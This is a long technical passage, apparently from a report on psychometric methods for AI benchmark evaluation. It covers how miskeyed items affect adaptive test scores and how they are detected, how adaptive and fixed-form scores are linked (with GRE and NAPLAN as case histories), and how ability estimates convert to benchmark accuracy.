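In longer tests, changing one mark moves the score by about a × SE², where a is the item's discrimination and SE is the standard error of the score. This is because the change shifts the left side of the likelihood equation by a, and that side falls by the total information, 1/SE², for each unit increase in θ. At ATLAS's strictest setting, with a standard error of 0.1 and a discrimination just above 3, one wrong mark moves the score by about 0.03. If a test stopped at a standard error of 0.3, the same mark would move it by about 0.28.

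On a fixed form of 1,000 items, one wrong answer key changes a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. As with calibration errors, this error cancels when the models being compared all lose the point. An adaptive test might give the item to only one of two models, and then the error would not cancel.

Still, fixed forms can contain many bad answer keys, and the best models often have nearly equal scores. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second place among the models compared after other researchers corrected GSM8K.

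### When later items repair the damage

In an adaptive test, a wrong mark also changes which items come next. *A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2026) treats this as the main reason adaptive tests are more vulnerable than paper tests to an early careless slip or lucky guess.

The bank from the five-item example has one item at every half unit of difficulty, with a = 1 for every item. A strong model, C, answers all items below difficulty 3 correctly and misses the rest. If the first item, at difficulty 0, has a wrong answer key, the algorithm drops to −0.5 and then to −1 before it starts to climb.

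| Items answered | C's score with a sound key | C's score with a bad first key |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No finite estimate, all correct | 1.53 |
| 7 | 3.63 | 2.63 |
| 10 | 2.84 | 2.47 |

None of C's first five items is harder than difficulty 1, and a test that stopped there would badly underrate C. By the tenth item, the gap has shrunk to 0.37, about half a standard error.

A faulty item's effect on the score keeps shrinking as the model answers more sound items. If all items have a = 1 and lie near the model's ability, one changed mark moves the score by about 4/n after n items, and the standard error is about 2/√n. After ten items, the shift is 0.4 and the standard error is 0.63. After forty, they are 0.1 and 0.32. The shift therefore shrinks faster than the standard error, provided the test goes on long enough and the bank has sound items at the model's true level. ATLAS helps by requiring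 at least 30 items. The score takes longer to recover if the faulty item is much steeper than the rest.

### Are adaptive tests more exposed?

Adaptive tests are less exposed to bad items in one respect, because they seldom select them. If an item's answer key was already wrong at calibration, strong models missed the item, so the fit gives it a low discrimination and the algorithm passes over it. Hofmann and colleagues checked this on MMLU, using a separate project's annotations of wrong labels. Random samples of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, while 100-item tests under Fluid Benchmarking contained 0.01, or about one in every hundred tests.

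Simulations of human testing also suggest that misfitting items have little effect on scores. In *The (non)impact of misfitting items in computerized adaptive testing*, DeMars (2022) gave simulated test-takers items whose curves were wrong near the ability where the items should have been most informative. Even when 30 percent of the items misfitted, the extra bias was small, and the reported standard error tended to be too low only at higher abilities. *CAT and Item Misfit*, a 2026 conference poster, reports that ability estimates were stable and that cleaning the item pool made little difference to accuracy.

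These results describe the typical test, but a bad key can still seriously distort an individual score. The bad item in the ten-item example had a = 2.5, which may seem too steep for a miskeyed item. Calibration may have overestimated a by chance. The fault may also have appeared after calibration, for instance because the grader cannot parse a new model's answer format. Or the calibration models may all have been too weak to expose the error. If the better ones all gave the same plausible wrong answer as the key, the item would look sound and steep until a stronger model gave the correct answer.

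That last case matters most for frontier models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no calibration model answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty, and that a model better than the whole calibration set will quickly reach them. Some of these items are hard and others have wrong answer keys, but correctness data alone cannot show which are which. ATLAS avoids this problem by discarding items with almost no variation in the answers, but it may also discard some good hard items.

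An adaptive test with a well-calibrated item bank is probably safer than a random sample of the same size for models within the calibration range. It may be less safe for models above that range, because the algorithm selects items from the part of the bank where nobody has had a chance to notice errors.

### Finding bad keys from the answers

If all items measure one ability, models that get one item right should tend to get the others right too. Truong and colleagues flagged items that departed from this pattern, using three measures of how well an item's marks agree with those on other items or with the total score. They applied this to nine benchmarks and had experts read the flagged questions. In the best case, 84 percent had clear flaws.

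Items can correlate negatively even when their answer keys are right. Suppose two correctly keyed items both need some reasoning skill, with a weight of 0.5, but a tendency to say "Yes" has a weight of 1 on one item and −1 on the other. If the skill and the tendency are independent and vary equally, the covariance between the items has the same sign as 0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = −0.75, so the items will tend to correlate negatively. An early version of the ATLAS paper reported that 3 to 6 percent of items had negative discrimination and attributed this to annotation errors. Some of those items may instead have depended on a second trait.

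Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, built a more specific test for bad keys. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, four of which test how well a model judges the better of several responses. Their method adds a ceiling d to the three-parameter curve:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The ceiling is the chance that an extremely strong model matches the key. It should be close to 1 for a sound item, however difficult. One could simply fit d and look for low values, but Land and Bikel found that the fitted values piled up near 0 and 1 and sometimes settled on a wrong solution. So they forced the choice:

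1. They removed items that produced no clear leading answer, or the same answer from every generative model.
2. They estimated each model's ability from the 16,300 items that agreed reasonably well with the models' overall order, so that suspicious items could not distort the scale.
3. They held those abilities fixed and fitted every remaining item twice, with the ceiling set to 1 and then to 0. The other three parameters were free both times.
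4. They subtracted the average log-likelihood per model under d = 1 from the average under d = 0. A positive difference puts the item on the list for review.

With a ceiling of 0, the curve falls from c towards zero as ability rises, so the comparison tests whether better models match the key more or less often. If five models have abilities from −2 to 2 and only the three weakest match the key, a falling curve can fit this almost perfectly, with an average log-likelihood near 0. The best rising curve is almost flat and has an average log-likelihood of about −0.7, so the difference is about 0.7. Real differences are smaller; one flagged item scored 0.158. The preferred answer in its key stated that women should take the lead in business meetings in Japan.

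The method flagged 874 items, of which 81 percent were wrong or debatable, compared with 3 percent of unflagged items. Leaving out the debatable ones, 95 percent of the top 200 had wrong keys. Much of this accuracy does not depend on the IRT model, since ranking items by how often the ten best models' answers differed from the key gave 91.5 percent in the top 200.

However, it was largely GPT-5.4 that judged which keys were wrong, based on other strong models' arguments for and against each key. If strong models make the same mistake, they will reject a correct key, and GPT-5.4 may well agree with them. Land and Bikel removed GPT-5.4 from the 114 models and got almost the same ranking, but they acknowledge that this does not rule out a shared bias. When they read the top flagged items themselves, they found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a key they would have called debatable.

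The method can flag questions whose answer keys are correct. It flagged six of the 165 items from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions whose expert-written keys Land and Bikel assumed were right. On these six, weaker models answered almost at random and stronger ones converged on a tempting wrong option. Removing such items automatically would delete the questions that strong models get wrong.

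The method also needs enough models. Precision in the top 100 was 98 percent with all 114 models, 97 percent with 57, 90 percent with 29 and 71 percent with seven.

A model that keeps matching answer keys known to be bad may have seen the benchmark's labels. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to rate responses, agreed with 78 percent of the flagged keys on preference benchmarks, compared with 38 percent for its peers. Land and Bikel treat this only as a reason to inspect its training data, because the model may instead share the tendencies of the people or systems that made the labels.

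### Why a whole-model fit statistic is not enough

Li and colleagues compared ATLAS's RMSEA values with those for existing fixed subsets and concluded that several widely used subsets fit badly. ATLAS's values are all below 0.07, while those for tinyBenchmarks, a collection of roughly 100-item samples, range from 364 to 647.

Values in the hundreds are more likely a sign that the statistic broke down. RMSEA is usually

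√((M₂ − df) / (N × df))

where M₂ measures the mismatch between the observed and predicted answers, df is the value that M₂ should have on average if the curves are right, and N is the number of models. With 4,000 models, an RMSEA of 364 would require M₂ to be about 500 million times its expected value. A numerical failure is a much better explanation than a curve that is wrong by that much. The table therefore says little about how well tinyBenchmarks fits, and gives no reason to prefer ATLAS on this ground.

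Predicting hidden answers is an easier check to interpret. Land and Bikel hid a random tenth of the answers, refitted the curves and predicted the hidden answers. The average log-loss, a penalty for confident wrong predictions, was 0.271, compared with 0.339 when they used only each item's overall pass rate. The fit was worst on the subsets with the most flagged items, and a single figure for the whole bank would not have shown this.

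### What a tester should do

Screening should start with the calibration data, where ideally every model has answered every item, because records from adaptive tests are much harder to use. *Early Detection of Item Miskey on a CAT* warns that the percentage correct and the item-total correlation lose most of their value in adaptive tests. These tests aim to give each model items it has an even chance of passing, so an ordinary item and a bad one can both end up near 50 percent correct. Few people see the same items, which makes screening harder still, so Stocking, Steffen and Eignor (2001), in *An Exploration of Potentially Problematic Adaptive Tests*, developed rules for flagging whole test records instead of individual items. Items that no calibration model passed should be checked separately, because most statistical screens drop them.

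People with the right expertise should then read the flagged items. If they agree on a better answer, the tester can correct the key, but must also regrade the calibration models' answers and refit the item, since its a and b were estimated from incorrect marks. Regrading requires the original answers, so a tester who kept only the marks will usually have to remove the item. The tester should also remove ambiguous items.

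Any change should apply to every model that received the item. Removing the item from a finished test path leaves the scoring equation valid, because the remaining answers have the same expected values at a given ability. A complete retest is often unnecessary. Potenza and Stocking (1994), in *Flawed Items in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, found that retesting from a cleaned pool gave no practical improvement over the usual remedies for human tests.

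Next, the tester should re-score the path without each item in turn. In the ten-item example with the bad key, removing any one of the nine ordinary items moves the score of 0.07 by at most 0.15, while removing the steep item raises it to 0.69. That jump is a good reason to read the steep item, but it doesn't justify deleting it, because a developer who deleted every item that lowered its model's score would get an inflated score even if all the keys were right.

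A robust estimator gives very surprising answers less weight. One simple version sets d, the maximum probability of a correct answer, slightly below 1, so that even an excellent model has a small chance of missing an item. *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* describes a simulation by Rulison and Loken in which this change, together with a weaker prior, reduced the error for strong test-takers who had missed the first two items, and their ability estimates rose faster afterwards.

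How much a ceiling changes the score depends on how surprising the wrong mark is. For an item with a = 2.5 that lies two units below the model's ability, a ceiling of 0.98 cuts the downward pull of a wrong mark by about three quarters. In the ten-item example, it would raise the score only from 0.07 to 0.08, because a miss on the steep item was never very unlikely. A robust score can also hide a real weakness if a strong model does fail easy questions, so it is best to report it beside the ordinary score and investigate any large gap. Surprising responses can also distort calibration, and *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (2025) applies robust methods to the item parameters. Person-fit statistics detect unusual test-takers rather than unusual items.

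Finally, the tester should check whether items behave differently across model families. Psychometricians use the term differential item functioning when two groups of equal ability have different chances of success on the same item. To detect it, the tester links the groups through anchor items and then estimates the item's difficulty separately in each group. Suppose an item with a = 1 has a difficulty of 0.2 for most models and −1 for one family. At ability 0, a model from that family has a 73 percent chance of success, while any other model has a 45 percent chance. If such items supply a tenth of the information in a test, the family's members score about 0.12 too high.

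Differences of this size occur in practice. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated items with their English versions. On MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48.3 percent of the items differed significantly in difficulty, and the mean shift was 1.14 units. Those differences were between languages, and model families may well differ less. Land and Bikel found that reward models, which are trained to rate responses, typically deviated from their own average ability by 0.2 to 0.5 on particular kinds of benchmark.

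The tester should again use the calibration data if possible. Kaptur, Kern and colleagues (2024) argue that traditional tests for differential item functioning have not worked well on adaptive records, and propose a two-level model that accounts for the running ability estimates. Families also contain many near-copies, which make the differences look more certain than they are. With 1,000 sound items and a 5 percent significance level, about 50 will appear different by chance.

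Correcting for a group difference is harder than finding one. Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model gained or lost from its tendency to do better on items with particular correct answers. A Phi-3 variant and a DeepSeek-R1 variant had total scores 14 items apart out of 5,761. Excluding this gain or loss moved the Phi-3 variant from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek-R1 variant from 344th to 97th. But in a separate experiment with 17 models, a similar adjustment reduced the correlation with the ranking obtained by scoring the full text of the options, from 0.98 to 0.88. A tester who finds that items favour one family should first try replacing them with items that don't. If there are too few replacements, the tester should publish the scores both with and without the original items.

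## Comparing adaptive and fixed-form scores in human testing

Testing agencies had to compare scores from different kinds of test long before AI developers did. Many ran a new adaptive version of an exam alongside the old paper one, and a university that received a 600 from each version needed to know whether the two scores meant the same thing. Comparing one AI model's fixed benchmark result with another's adaptive score raises much the same problem. The agencies' studies and public arguments show how such comparisons can go wrong, even when the item parameters and answer keys are sound.

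### Lord's equity condition

The usual standard is equity, a condition Frederic Lord set out in 1980. Two versions of a test meet it if no test-taker has reason to prefer one over the other. *The Goal of Equity within and between Computerized Adaptive Tests* (Thomasson, 1997) applied the idea to adaptive and paper tests. At a minimum, a person's scores on the two versions should be as interchangeable as possible in what they measure and how precisely they measure it.

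Strict equity requires both versions to give the same distribution of possible scores at every ability. Lord showed that real tests almost never meet this condition, because they would have to be free of error or so closely matched that their scores would need no conversion. Researchers therefore check parts of the condition. *Evaluating Comparability in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Wang and Kolen, 2001) sets out criteria for doing so, and *Evaluation of Comparability of Scores and Passing Decisions for Different Item Pools* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) applies them. First-order equity means that a person's expected score is the same on both versions. Second-order equity means that both versions measure that person equally precisely. Passing-score equity means that the person's chance of passing is the same on both.

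An adaptive test and a fixed form can satisfy the first of these and fail the other two. Test developers often fill a fixed form with highly discriminating items of average difficulty. *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Weiss, 2011) explains that such a test is precise for people near that difficulty and much less precise for everyone else. An adaptive test can keep its precision across the scale if the bank has enough items at each level.

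Suppose a fixed form has 100 items, all with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0, and an adaptive test gives 100 items with a = 1 whose difficulty always matches the test-taker's ability. At ability 0, both have a standard error of 0.20. Suppose also that the passing score is 2.25. The table is based on the assumptions that the errors are normally distributed and both scores are right on average.

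| True ability | Standard error, fixed | Standard error, adaptive | Chance of passing, fixed | Chance of passing, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 21% | 11% |
| 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 75% | 89% |

The weaker candidate, who should fail, roughly doubles the chance of passing by choosing the fixed form. The stronger candidate has a better chance of passing on the adaptive test. These differences arise even though neither version favours anyone on average. Most real fixed forms include some harder and easier items, which would shrink the differences but not remove them.

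A programme could restore equity by making its adaptive test as imprecise as the paper test at the extremes. Wang and Kolen argue that programmes often have practical reasons to keep the two versions comparable, even if they lose some of the advantages of adaptive testing.

### Three changes at once

When an exam moves from paper to adaptive testing, people usually read the questions on a screen, an algorithm chooses which questions they get, and their score is an ability estimate instead of the number of correct answers. Each of these changes can affect scores, and each needs a different remedy.

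Pommerich (2004), in *Developing Computerized Versions of Paper-and-Pencil Tests*, isolated the effect of the screen by giving the same fixed forms on paper and on computer to students in the last two years of American high school. In the first study, students did better on the computer in English, possibly because the software highlighted the phrase each question was about. In reading, they did better on paper. The computer users had to scroll slowly through the passages, while the paper users may have remembered where on the page they read something. Pommerich then changed the software and ran a second study, which still found some differences.

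The effects were mostly small, but Pommerich warns that strong effects on individual items can cancel out in the total score. They are less likely to cancel out on an adaptive test, where one person may get mostly items that are awkward to read on a screen.

AI models don't have this problem, but the prompt template, answer format and available tools can differ between a fixed benchmark run and an adaptive one. Those differences presumably affect scores in a similar way, and a tester should remove them before attributing a score gap to the choice of items.

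Researchers can separate the effect of adaptive item selection from the effect of the screen by comparing two computer versions of a test. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, did this when it introduced the adaptive version. *The Introduction and Comparability of the Computer Adaptive GRE General Test* (Durso, Golub-Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared the adaptive test with a fixed-item computer version and found that the verbal and quantitative scores were comparable but the analytical scores were not. A second study found the analytical gap large enough to need correcting, so ETS adjusted the conversion from adaptive results to reported scores. One section of an exam can therefore pass a comparability check while another fails, even when the same organisation builds both in the same way.

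Adaptive selection can also change what a test covers. Thomasson simulated an adaptive test that followed the content of a 25-item paper mathematics test. The simulated test varied its mix of topics with ability and limited how often each item could appear. These controls did not severely reduce precision.

Paper tests also let people go back and change an answer. According to *Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision* (Wang, Fellouris and Chang, 2015), no adaptive programme in operation at the time allowed this. The ban stops test-takers from missing items on purpose to get easy ones and then correcting everything, but it also leaves careless slips in the record. The paper proposes a scoring model that takes into account which wrong option a person chose. The model treats a revised answer as a choice among the options the person has not yet tried,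 which gives partial credit for a correction. The paper proves that the resulting estimate converges on the person's true ability as the test gets longer, whichever answers they revise.

### How the scoring method changes the result

The third change is hard to avoid, because the number of correct answers on an adaptive test says so little.

Even on a fixed form, this changes the scores. On a form with 40 items, all with a = 1 and b = 0, someone with 20 correct answers has an estimated ability of 0, someone with 30 has 1.10 and someone with 38 has 2.94. The ten extra answers from 20 to 30 add 1.10, while the eight from 30 to 38 add 1.84. A table can still convert between the number of correct answers and ability, because each number corresponds to exactly one ability. This isn't possible when the items differ in discrimination, because equal numbers of correct answers can then give different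 abilities.

Wang and Kolen tried to find out how much each part of an adaptive test contributes to the difference. Their criteria for comparability fall into three groups:

- validity, which concerns whether the versions measure the same thing
- psychometric properties, which include equity but also whether a whole population would get the same distribution of scores with the same reliability
- statistical assumptions and the conditions in which people take the test

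They concentrated on the psychometric properties and simulated adaptive tests from a pool of mathematics items from the ACT, an American college admission test. They varied the content balancing, the limits on item use, the test length, and the size and choice of the pool. All of these affected comparability, but they found that a large part of the incomparability may come from the switch from number-correct scoring to ability estimates.

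If that holds more widely, a programme could spend years refining its item selection and still have most of the problem. The scoring method is the easiest of the three causes to isolate, because a tester who has kept the answers to every item on the fixed form can score them both ways. AI benchmark records usually include these answers, so testers have no good reason to compare an adaptive ability estimate with a raw percentage and attribute the whole difference to adaptive testing.

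### Linking the two versions

If differences remain, the programme can link the scores. Linear linking matches the average and the spread. It converts an adaptive score x into a paper score y by

y = μ_Y + σ_Y × (x − μ_X) / σ_X

where μ_X and σ_X are the mean and standard deviation of the adaptive scores, and μ_Y and σ_Y those of the paper scores. If adaptive abilities average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and paper scores average 500 with a standard deviation of 100, an ability of 1.0 becomes 600.

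Equipercentile linking matches scores that have the same percentile rank. If 90 percent of people score below 1.4 on the adaptive test, then 1.4 is converted to the paper score that 90 percent of people fall below. This method can follow a curved relation between the two scales, such as the one in the 40-item example, but it needs more data, particularly at the extremes, where few people score.

Both methods require separating differences between the tests from differences between the people who took them. The programme can give both versions to the same people, give each version to a randomly chosen group, or include common anchor items.

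Eignor (1993), in *Deriving Comparable Scores for Computer Adaptive and Conventional Tests*, gave a prototype adaptive version and the paper form of the SAT, the American college admission test, to just over 500 people. Some took the adaptive version first and others took the paper form first, so that practice and fatigue would affect both versions. Administrative problems spoiled the random assignment, so Eignor did not pool the two groups. He tried both methods in each group, chose the linear one, and averaged the two groups' results. The new conversions were quite similar to those for the paper form, but in places they differed by as much as 20 points, on a scale that runs from 200 to 800 for each section. That difference could matter to an applicant near a cut-off, though some of it may be sampling error because only about 250 people took the tests in each order.

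AI testers can use the same design much more easily. A language model that starts each run with an empty context has no fatigue or memory from the previous test, so the order of the tests doesn't matter unless someone trains the model on the items between tests.

Linking cannot make two tests equally precise, and when their precision differs, it forces a choice between two kinds of comparability. Suppose 80 percent of the variance in paper scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is error, while for the adaptive test the figure is 90 percent. This percentage is the test's reliability. The programme gives both sets of scores a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. Someone whose true ability is two standard deviations above average can then expect

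500 + 2 × 100 × √0.8 = 679

on paper, and 690 on the adaptive test. Someone equally far below average can expect 321 on paper and 310 on the adaptive test. The strong candidate should take the adaptive version and the weak one should take the paper version, although the two score distributions match perfectly. The programme could instead make the expected scores equal at every ability, but the paper scores would then spread out more, and more people would get extreme scores on paper than on the adaptive test.

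Adaptive and fixed-form scores can correlate highly and still be imprecise predictors of each other for individual students. *Computer Adaptive vs. Non-adaptive Medical Progress Testing* (2024) reports that 1,432 Dutch medical students took both kinds of test, again in different orders, and their scores correlated at 0.834. This is encouraging because it is about what one would expect if both tests measured the same thing and each had a reliability of 0.83. But predicting a student's score on one test from the other still leaves a typical error of 0.55 standard deviations.

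### Do different item pools give the same decisions?

Many programmes rotate several item pools for security, so two people taking the same adaptive exam may get items from different pools. Wang, Wang and colleagues studied two American licensing exams that each had four pools. The programmes supplied their item parameters and operating rules, so the researchers could simulate the exams closely.

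Each exam gives at least 60 items. It then stops when the estimated ability is more than 1.65 standard errors above or below the passing score, or when it reaches the maximum of 250 items on one exam or 180 on the other. For each pool, Wang and colleagues simulated 1,000 tests at each of 81 ability levels.

They measured how often a person would get the same decision twice. If someone passes with probability q₁ on one pool and q₂ on another, the chance of two matching decisions is

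q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)

A person with a 60 percent chance of passing each of two tests gets the same decision on both only 52 percent of the time. People far from the passing score almost always get the same decision. Averaged over the actual mix of candidates, decisions on the first exam matched 92.7 percent of the time, whether the two tests used different pools or the same one. On the second exam, they matched 92.8 percent of the time with different pools and 92.9 percent with the same pool. Changing the pool made practically no difference, since about 7 percent of candidates would get a different result on a second attempt even with the same pool.

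This is good evidence that the pools were equally hard and equally informative. But the simulated answers followed the same item parameters that the researchers used for scoring, so the study could not reveal calibration errors, leaked items or incorrect answer keys. The programmes had also built the pools to match, with more than 1,200 items in each and almost the same average difficulty. Two AI item banks from different developers would be much less closely matched.

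In the simulations, estimates near the passing score were also biased away from it by up to about 0.11, probably because the stopping rule ends the test when a chance run of answers moves the estimate far enough from that score. The usual formula for the standard error overstated the precision. On the first exam, the calculated standard error fell to about 0.17 near the passing score, while the actual spread of the estimates was around 0.28. An AI evaluation that stops as soon as a model is clearly above or below a threshold could have both problems, making the reported margin look larger and more certain than it should.

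### The dispute over the adaptive GRE

ETS had stopped offering the paper GRE in most places by 1999. Critics soon made several separate complaints about the adaptive version, which people tended to treat as one in public debate.

Some complaints were about unequal access. John Katzman, who ran the test-preparation company The Princeton Review, told The Daily Princetonian (2000) that the computer format helped people who were used to computers, and that these people were more often wealthier. This complaint would apply equally to a fixed-form test taken on a computer.

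Others concerned the scores themselves. FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, wrote in *ETS Closes Computer Testing Sites* that flaws in ETS's secret scoring system had led to miscalculated scores. ETS seems to have conceded at least part of this. *Psychometrics Behind Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Chang, 2013) cites a 2000 *Chronicle of Higher Education* article headlined "ETS finds flaws in the way online GRE rates some students".

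The time limit is one possible cause. *Effects of Differentially Time-Consuming Tests on Computer-Adaptive Test Scores* reports that strong test-takers on the GRE typically got questions that took longer to answer, so more of them had to guess at the end. The scoring model does not account for long strings of guesses, which can cause substantial errors in the ability estimate. Test-takers who got more time-consuming questions also appeared to score lower than others of similar ability. The same problems could affect the scores of an AI model with a fixed token budget for the whole test.

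None of this contradicts the 1995 GRE comparability study. Two versions of a test can have comparable average scores even if one gives a small number of people badly wrong scores. ETS therefore needed to look for unusual individual records as well.

In 2002, ETS suspended the computer GRE in China, Taiwan and South Korea and went back to paper after its investigators found websites in Asian languages that offered questions still in use. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) reports that graduate school deans had complained that some applicants' English was much weaker than their scores suggested. *A D-Minus for Computer Exams* (Mayfield, 2002) reports that Bob Schaeffer of FairTest called computer testing "not ready for prime time" and argued that using the same question pool for two or three months invited people to memorise it. It also reports ETS's reply that it had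 found breaches in only three of the more than 40 places it had examined, and that it was being pragmatic rather than retreating from computer tests.

The leaks came from reusing questions for months, and a fixed computer test that reused its questions would have leaked too. FairTest therefore went too far in taking the return to paper as an admission that adaptive testing was still experimental. Schaeffer's narrower point about reuse was right, and it applies directly to AI item banks that stay in use while new models train on text from the internet. Since 2011, the GRE has adapted only between sections instead of after every question.

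### NAPLAN 2018

Australia's dispute was about whether adaptive and fixed-form scores could be compared. About a million pupils in years 3, 5, 7 and 9 take NAPLAN, the national test of literacy and numeracy, each year. In 2018 about a fifth of them took a new online version, which gave them easier or harder groups of questions depending on their earlier answers. The rest took a fixed paper test. The Australian Curriculum, Assessment and Reporting Authority (ACARA) intended to report everyone's results on one scale.

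ACARA had planned to release preliminary results on 8 August, but several heads of state education departments questioned whether the two versions were statistically comparable after seeing their own pupils' scores, according to reporting by the broadcaster ABC recounted in School News' *Controversy* (2018).

Les Perelman, formerly of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then wrote a report with a contribution from Walter Haney of Boston College. According to The New Daily's *US experts* (2018), he argued that the versions were not comparable and that publishing the results on My School, the government's school comparison website, would be misleading. In *Progress towards NAPLAN reform*, the NSW Teachers Federation, the New South Wales teachers' union, quotes the report's main technical complaint that nobody had published a study equating the two versions.

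ACARA's chief executive, Robert Randall, said that its analysts and outside measurement experts had found the data valid and comparable, according to Education Matters' *Online NAPLAN results in the spotlight*. The Conversation's *Why the NAPLAN results delay is a storm in a teacup* defended ACARA on the ground that both versions would be on a common scale. ACARA released the results a few weeks late.

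The defence in The Conversation is weaker than it sounds. Any linking procedure produces a common scale, even when its data are bad, so the existence of the scale cannot show that the linking worked. The critics' argument was also incomplete, because the lack of a published study meant that outsiders could not check the claim, but did not show that the scores were wrong. Comparing online and paper averages would not have settled this either, because schools were moving online in stages and those that moved first may have differed from the rest.

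ACARA could have answered much of the criticism by publishing the design of its linking study, the number of pupils in it, and the size of the remaining differences at low, middle and high scores. The public assurances from experts who had seen the data did not include these details.

### What a link assumes

The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional associations, require anyone who claims that scores from different forms of a test are interchangeable to provide "a clear rationale and supporting evidence" (Standard 5.12, quoted by Wang, Wang and colleagues). An adaptive test creates a new form for almost every test-taker, so the evidence has to cover the item bank and the rules that build the forms, not just one pair of forms.

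In *Comparability of Individual Students' Scores on the "Same Test"*, DePascale and Gong accept adaptive and fixed versions as the same test if both follow the same blueprint, the plan for what the test covers and how. They consider shortened versions a borderline case because these are probably less reliable and often leave out some types of item. They also stress that no statistical procedure can make scores comparable by itself if the designs differ too much.

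A well-designed linking study can establish which adaptive score corresponds on average to which fixed-form score in the population studied, and how uncertain that correspondence is. Linking assumes that both versions measure the same ability. If the fixed benchmark rewards long reasoning and the adaptive one cuts it off, scores can still be converted, but two models with the same converted score may be good at different things. Linking also assumes that the relation between the scores stays the same for later test-takers and conditions.

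How closely the scores must match depends on how they will be used. Center for Assessment's *Comparability of Scores on the Same Test* treats this as a matter of policy and professional judgement, which varies with the claim and the stakes. An average difference of 0.1 may be harmless when a developer is tracking progress during training. For a pass-or-fail decision, the tester should report how many models near the threshold would get a different result on the other version.

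The last assumption is the most doubtful for AI. Human testing programmes can usually expect next year's candidates to resemble this year's, but a new frontier model may be stronger than every model in the linking study. In that case, the tester should give the new model both versions and check whether the old conversion still holds.

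## Converting an adaptive score into accuracy on the whole benchmark

Linking matches scores on one test to scores on another, but many readers of an AI evaluation want to know what percentage of the whole benchmark the model would answer correctly. Most published results report this percentage, and an ability score of 1.45 means little to someone who has never seen the item bank.

The percentage of items a model gets right on its own adaptive test can't stand in for its accuracy on the whole benchmark. On a long test, the algorithm brings both weak and strong models close to 50 percent. If a model gets a much higher percentage right, the most likely reason is that the item bank ran out of hard items.

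A tester can estimate accuracy on the whole benchmark by relying on the IRT model to predict how the AI model would have answered the questions it wasn't given. Alternatively, the tester can draw questions at random with known probabilities, which works even if the IRT model's predictions are poor.

### Predicting the unasked items

At a given ability, each item's curve gives a chance of success. The average of these chances over all N items in the bank is the expected accuracy:

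T(θ) = (1/N) Σ Pᵢ(θ)

Psychometricians call T the test characteristic curve. Suppose half the items in a bank have difficulty −1, the other half have difficulty 1, and all have a = 1. Model A, with an ability of −0.55, should answer 61 percent of the easier half and 18 percent of the harder half correctly, or about 39 percent overall. Model B, with an ability of 1.45, should answer 92 and 61 percent correctly, or about 77 percent overall.

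The uncertainty in the ability estimate carries over to accuracy. One standard error of 0.96 on either side of A's ability gives accuracies from about 23 to 58 percent, and the same step around B's gives about 60 to 89 percent. A five-item test therefore measures accuracy very imprecisely. With a standard error of 0.1, A's range would shrink to about 2 percentage points on either side.

Accuracy has the advantage over ability of not depending on the scale's zero and unit. On the second team's scale from the earlier linking example, A's ability was −3.1 instead of −0.55, but it still converts to 39 percent accuracy.

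The converted accuracy depends on which items are in the bank. ATLAS leaves out the easiest items, so accuracy on its bank will usually be lower than accuracy on the original benchmark. Suppose a bank leaves out 300 items from a 1,000-item benchmark. If model A would pass 97 percent of those items and 39 percent of the rest, its accuracy is 39 percent on the bank and 56 percent on the full benchmark. A tester who reports a converted percentage should say which set of items it refers to.

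Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, introduced a refinement called p-IRT, short for performance-IRT. It uses the real answers for the n items the model received and predictions for the rest:

accuracy ≈ (n/N) × (share correct on the n items) + (1 − n/N) × (average P on the other items)

The misleading raw percentage does not distort this estimate, because it is applied only to the items the model answered. In a large bank, those items carry very little weight. When ATLAS gives a model 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 items, the model's real answers supply 0.7 percent of the weight and the fitted curves supply the rest.

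### How large the errors are

Li and colleagues applied p-IRT to ATLAS's scores and compared the results with each model's actual accuracy on the whole bank. They did the same with 100 randomly chosen items. The table gives the average errors, in percentage points, under ATLAS's strictest stopping rule.

| Benchmark | Items used by ATLAS | Error with ATLAS | Error with 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|
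| HellaSwag | 41 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| ARC | 89 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

These errors are small enough for tracking progress. ATLAS needed fewer items than the random baseline, but the random items gave a smaller error on three of the five benchmarks. This is not very surprising, since ATLAS picks items to estimate ability precisely rather than to predict accuracy.

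Longer tests barely reduced the error. On WinoGrande, it was 5.0 points with 32 items and 4.8 with 70. If chance had caused most of the error, doubling the number of items should have cut it by about 30 percent. The remaining error probably comes mainly from the curves, and more answers from the same model won't fix those.

The choice of curve can greatly affect the error in the converted accuracy. On ARC, two-parameter curves gave a slightly smaller ability error than three-parameter curves (0.076 versus 0.084) but more than twice the accuracy error (6.8 points versus 3.2). So a close match between short-test and whole-bank abilities does not show that the conversion to accuracy works.

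*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) points out that studies of this kind usually test their predictions against an average that includes the items the model has already answered. On ARC, those items make up about 11 percent of the bank. Including them is right for reporting accuracy on that exact bank, but it overstates how well the method predicts answers to new questions. The paper scores its own predictions only on held-out questions.

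### When ability and accuracy rank models differently

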